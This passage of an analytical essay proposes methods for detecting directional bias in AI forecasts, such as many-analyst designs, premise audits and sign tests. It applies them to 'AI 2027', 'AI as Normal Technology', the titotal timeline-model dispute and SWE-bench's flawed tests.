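| Gap between company and nonprofit teams | Teams per group |
| --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |

With 31 pro-immigration and nine anti-immigration teams, Borjas and Breznau could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.06 standard deviations or more by this standard. Testing whether the gap changes with the label would require more teams, about 500 in total to detect a change of half a standard deviation.

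*The reliability of replications*, from the same project as the immigration experiment, gives lower numbers, with 76 researchers enough to detect a small effect. But that calculation compares one group with a fixed value, and comparing two groups to the same standard takes about four times as many people. For AI, the main obstacle would be finding company analysts. Even a study of the simple half-deviation gap would need 63 of them, each working alone, and LEAP's early surveys included 76 people in industry. The organisers could offer co-authorship regardless of the results, as Breznau and colleagues did, but many companies might not let their staff take part.

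### Biases that identical data conceal

Teams that receive the same data also inherit its flaws. METR thinks the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty to its time horizons than the choice of analysis does. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived software exercises and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 samples fell in the range from one to four hours, where the leading systems were in 2025, and that their topics are public. A company could therefore train its systems on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Even if 100 teams analysed METR's data and agreed perfectly, they could all overestimate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

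Analysts can also agree because they share a bias. A City Journal article about the immigration study notes that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, and warns that a scientific consensus can be biased. Similarly, if researchers at companies and nonprofits all believe that AI will transform the world, they may choose methods that exaggerate its abilities. Including analysts who doubt this could reveal the shared bias, although the doubters might have a bias of their own.

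The method also can't detect bias in which studies get done. A funder that pays for ten trials of whether chatbots help novices make weapons, and none of whether they help doctors stop an outbreak, will get a one-sided literature even if every analysis is flawless. To look for this bias, the organisers could ask company and nonprofit researchers, before any data exist, which trial they would run with the same budget. If nonprofit researchers mostly proposed trials that could only reveal dangers, and company researchers mostly proposed trials that could only reveal benefits, the two groups would differ in the questions they choose even if they analysed the same data alike.

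## Auditing the checkable premises of arguments about AI catastrophe

Most people learn about AI risk from essays and scenarios rather than data sets. An essay or scenario can contain dozens of facts and forecasts, and its author can lean toward alarm or reassurance by getting several of them slightly wrong in the same direction. An investigator can look for this lean without knowing the true risk, because she can look up many of the premises, such as a company's revenue or an AI system's score on a test.

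An auditor first lists the argument's premises and sorts them into factual, conceptual and moral ones. Before checking the evidence, she writes down, for each factual premise, which kind of error would make the conclusion more alarming and which would make it more reassuring. If most of an author's errors favour the author's own conclusion, that is a sign of directional bias, provided that an unbiased author's errors would be equally likely to go either way.

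### Two arguments from April 2025

Two well-known arguments published in the same month reach opposite conclusions. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

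The essay contains all three kinds of premise. One factual premise is that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. One conceptual premise is that "superintelligence", as people usually define it, is incoherent. A third premise, that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow AI developers to scale up experiments on people rapidly, is partly moral. The investigator can check only the prediction in this premise, because no evidence can settle whether societies should allow such rapid scaling.

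Auditing a scenario takes extra care because its authors may not think its details are likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. The overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The dates are therefore fair to check, but a wrong date counts against the authors' judgment less than a failed forecast would.

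### How *AI 2027* has fared

Here are six of the scenario's premises, with the evidence that its authors cite in their own assessments:

| Premise in *AI 2027* | Evidence | Error leans toward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Alarm |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion | Reassurance |
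| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Probably behind pace | Alarm |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Alarm |
| The leading company can protect itself against crime syndicates and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Companies probably fall short | Reassurance |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months | Roughly right |

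The scenario's errors don't all favour its conclusion. It overestimated how fast AI would learn to repair software, but it also overestimated how well companies would secure their systems, which made the world look safer than it is. For some premises, it is unclear whether an error makes catastrophe look more or less likely. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo think the real lead in late 2025 was two months at most. A closer race may tempt companies to neglect safety, but it also makes it harder for one company to seize control. The investigator should leave such premises out.

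The 65% figure for the scenario's pace in 2025 depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their grades. They gave each prediction a pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Averaging by category gave roughly 65%. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They chose the less flattering figure as their headline, which is some evidence that they weren't grading to protect their reputation.

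In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Kokotajlo summarised it as about 75%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the team also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures. The team's largest miss was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, but the team thinks AI has obviously become more prominent and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but forecasters who look for a better measure only after a miss will tend to grade themselves too generously.

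Some of the scenario's predictions are still unresolved. On a typical trajectory at *AI 2027*'s speed, AI would complete coding tasks about three working weeks long with 80% success by the end of 2026. The METR result from May, described earlier, was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If three working weeks are 120 hours, the METR figure would have to double more than five times in under eight months.

### The dispute over the timeline model

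The AI Futures Project published a model alongside the scenario to show that 2027 was a plausible date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a computational physicist, examined its code and assumptions. One version of the model assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones fit into a finite period:

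4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, even if it starts at a nanosecond. titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% figure as certain, although the results depend heavily on it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's team argued in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings should be slower when AI is less capable. They also argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. This part of the dispute is conceptual, so checking facts won't resolve it.

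Other points concerned plain mistakes. The team had argued that progress was accelerating partly because companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make public progress look faster than the underlying progress, so they counted against the team's conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The code also exaggerated how soon AI would speed up research. It used a speedup factor of 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this made the median date nine months later.

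Together, the corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The net error was large and favoured the scenario's conclusion. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a review of the exchange, thanks titotal for the substance of his critique but argues that he sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

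The team replied that errors of this size are normal in a young field, and gave examples of errors in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo thought a forecaster at OpenAI had overestimated the running cost of transformative AI by a huge factor. Correcting another researcher's model had moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. These examples show that others make large errors in the reassuring direction, but the team chose them to make that point, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

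The team also paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes, which is a good way to get errors corrected whichever direction they bias the forecast. The scenario's dates were already close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, so the flawed model may have made 2027 more convincing to readers without being the reason he believed it.

### How "AI as Normal Technology" has fared

The same check gives a different pattern for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay:

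| Premise in "AI as Normal Technology" | Evidence | Error leans toward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours | Coverage of the survey confirms nearly 40% | No error found |
| AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous | Mixed evidence from radiology | Unclear |
| AI's effect on real software engineering appears modest | True in early 2025, doubtful by 2026 | Reassurance, if read as a forecast |
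| AI won't clearly outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections | Disputed | Reassurance, if wrong |
| AI won't clearly outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests | Hard to test | Reassurance, if wrong |
| AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, not in one jump | No single jump, but fast growth | Unclear |

The adoption figures are sound but old. According to The Decoder, the survey also found that 28% of employees used generative AI for work and about one in nine used it daily. The essay adds that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of work hours, so the estimate seems to be based on AI making an hour of work 25% more productive. Use has clearly grown since then, and the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue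 more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. Revenue doesn't measure hours of work, but such fast growth is hard to reconcile with a technology that takes decades to spread.

Radiology shows why a single example rarely settles a premise. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, and that Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. This supports the essay's view that AI won't suddenly replace skilled workers. But the hospital also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, so AI spread quickly in a field where mistakes are dangerous.

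For software engineering, the answer depends on the date. An early-2025 METR trial found that experienced developers took longer with AI tools, so "modest" if anything overstated the benefit when the essay came out. A later METR study found that the tools made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considers an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The employees probably exaggerate, as Kokotajlo's team acknowledges, but if they exaggerated about equally in both surveys, the increase is still informative.

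Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting may already be wrong, since the Hindustan Times has reported that AI beats some of the best human forecasters. But they made it particularly about teams of trained humans with simple software tools, which are harder to beat than individuals. Their prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds, because they dismiss experiments in which a chatbot talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. An experiment that met their standard would have to get people to harm themselves, which no ethics board would allow.

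The authors' later comments make the thesis harder to refute. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they noted that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange and suggested that readers persuaded by this disappointment may not have understood the thesis. In the essay, they say their main argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because companies would still need time to build products and people would need time to change how they work. They also describe their worldview as almost tautological, and add that opposing worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them.

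A reader of *AI as Normal Technology*, writing in German, asks what evidence could refute its thesis if slow and fast adoption, and small and large harms, all count as normal. Another, from Argentina, points out that the essay relies on capable regulators and courts, which much of the world lacks. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be true, but readers' motives are not evidence against the essay's premises.

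### Measurement errors also have a direction

The investigator also has to check the measurements she uses as evidence. *AI 2027* missed its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix 500 bugs in real software and automated tests check the results. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

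These flaws push scores in opposite directions. Faulty tests make AI look less capable, which is reassuring, while prior exposure makes it look more capable, which is alarming. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If no correct solution could pass them, a system that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted. *AI 2027* was still wrong about the score by a wide margin, but the miss is weaker evidence about AI's real ability than it first seemed.

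OpenAI's choice to inspect difficult problems also affected which errors it could find. Its sample contained mostly failures, which can reveal tests that reject good work, and few of the successes that could reveal tests that accept bad work. To find out whether the benchmark overstates or understates ability, an investigator would need to inspect a random sample of both successes and failures.

### Counting errors in each direction

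Suppose an investigator checks an essay, finds 18 factual errors, and sees that 14 favour the author's conclusion. The sign test gives the probability of such a split if each error were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sequences of 18 tosses, and 4,048 of them have at least 14 heads. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction as well:

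probability = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 3%

The test uses only the premises that turn out to be wrong, and most audits find too few of these to detect bias. The table for *AI 2027* has three errors toward alarm and two toward reassurance, which is the most even split five errors can have. Even five errors in the same direction would happen by chance 6% of the time. The table for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has even fewer clear errors, so neither table is evidence of bias.

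A result of 3% also doesn't mean that the author is 97% likely to be biased. Among 100 unbiased authors with 18 errors each, about three would have a split this uneven. Those three would tend to reach more extreme conclusions, because most of their errors push the same way. If extreme conclusions attract more readers, then among unbiased authors whose arguments become famous enough to audit, more than 3% will have a split this uneven.

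The coin-toss assumption can also fail because the world surprises everyone. Suppose AI progresses so much faster than expected that 80% of an honest author's errors are underestimates. At least 14 of 18 errors would then be underestimates about 72% of the time. As a small example, the mid-January forecast about time horizons in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Comparing authors who wrote at the same time helps, since a surprise can't make one author overestimate and another underestimate the same progress.

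### When errors share a source

The sign test requires independent errors, but errors in an argument often have a common cause. Suppose nine of the 14 favourable errors follow from one mistaken belief about how quickly computers get cheaper. The investigator should count those nine as one error, which leaves six errors in favour of the conclusion and four against. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 75% of the time, so the test no longer provides evidence of bias.

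An auditor who graded *AI 2027*'s estimates separately for each date would count the same mistake several times. The AI Futures Project says that its estimate of AI's contribution to research in early 2025 was too high because METR's trial showing that AI slowed developers down had not yet come out when the scenario was published. Every later estimate built on that starting point was also too high. In a comment on a review by Second Thoughts, one of the authors explains that the scenario's low grade on research speed comes mostly from this revised starting point, not from slower growth since.

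Errors can skew a forecast in the same direction without a common motive behind them. In his retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Scott Alexander writes that her largest error was assuming that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. This and a few smaller errors made her forecast date later, although working for a foundation worried about AI gave her, if anything, a motive to err the other way.

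### What an audit can miss

Auditors choose which premises to check, and a hostile auditor can always find a few bad ones. Davies claims in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* that the AI 2027 scenario repeatedly cites reports that don't support its predictions. If he is right, those citations are errors, but the predictions could still come true. A commenter on his post considered titotal's criticisms more serious. On that view, an auditor who counted ten bad citations as ten errors and the faulty code titotal criticized as one would rank the problems in the wrong order.

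How far each error moves the conclusion is a better measure of bias than the number of errors. The auditor corrects one premise at a time, recalculates the result, and records the size and direction of the change. Suppose that four corrections each make the predicted date of superhuman AI a month earlier, and a fifth makes it nine months later. Four of the five errors lean toward reassurance, but the fifth leans toward alarm and outweighs them by nine months to four. This method works only for arguments with an explicit model, such as *AI 2027*. For an essay, the auditor would have to judge how much each error matters.

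Authors who grade their own work know the details best but also have the most to lose from low grades. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* scores a blogger's predictions with the help of his own AI system. Its first version had ten possible grades, but readers noticed that seven of them were "flavors of being right", and the revised version has five. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another argument for rapid AI progress, lists the conditions that would change each grade, so readers can catch any later change to the standard.

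Even if every factual premise is true, the conclusion may not follow. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that electricity took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their factories, but this supports their conclusion only if AI can't do much of the redesigning that it requires. *AI 2027* could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong that capable AI would turn against people. One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares human goals until something goes badly wrong. An audit therefore mainly covers the premises about speed, but the adversarial collaboration found that people who disagree about extinction disagree mostly about what capable systems would do.

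### Blinded selection and opposed auditors

To stop auditors from picking convenient premises, someone who takes no further part in the audit should list every factual premise in both arguments, rewrite them in neutral language without the authors' names, and draw 40 from each argument at random. Before the auditors see any evidence, they record which way an error in each premise would lean. For the premise that AI does 3% of office work, for example, they would record that a higher true figure means the author leaned toward reassurance. Some premises will still be recognisable, so the investigator should ask the auditors to guess each one's source and check whether their grades depend on the guess.

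Two auditors with opposing views should then grade every premise separately, and the investigator should count only the errors they both accept. If a worried auditor and a sceptic agree on 18 errors and their directions, neither auditor's bias can easily explain the result. The investigator should also report the errors that only one auditor accepted. If the worried auditor alone found ten errors toward reassurance, and the sceptic alone found ten toward alarm, the auditors are probably biased.

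Authors can also use blinding when they build a model. Before he knew what his answers implied for a revised model, Lifland estimated how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon should be. His answers suggested that the original curve was too aggressive at short time horizons. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three different methods gave him almost the same date for automated coding, and became slightly more confident. But Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before he set some of his numbers.

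To test whether funding affects authors' premises, the investigator would need to audit many authors, not just two arguments, and compare them by employer. Suppose she finds ten errors each in the work of 20 company authors and 20 nonprofit authors, and 60% of the nonprofit errors lean toward alarm, compared with 40% of the company errors. If all the errors were independent, the standard error of this 20-point difference would be about 5 points. If any two errors by the same author had a correlation of 0.3, each group's 200 errors would carry as much information as 54 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 9 points. The difference would then barely be statistically significant. The comparison would no longer need the coin-toss assumption, because an unexpectedly fast or slow period of AI progress would shift both groups' errors in the same direction.
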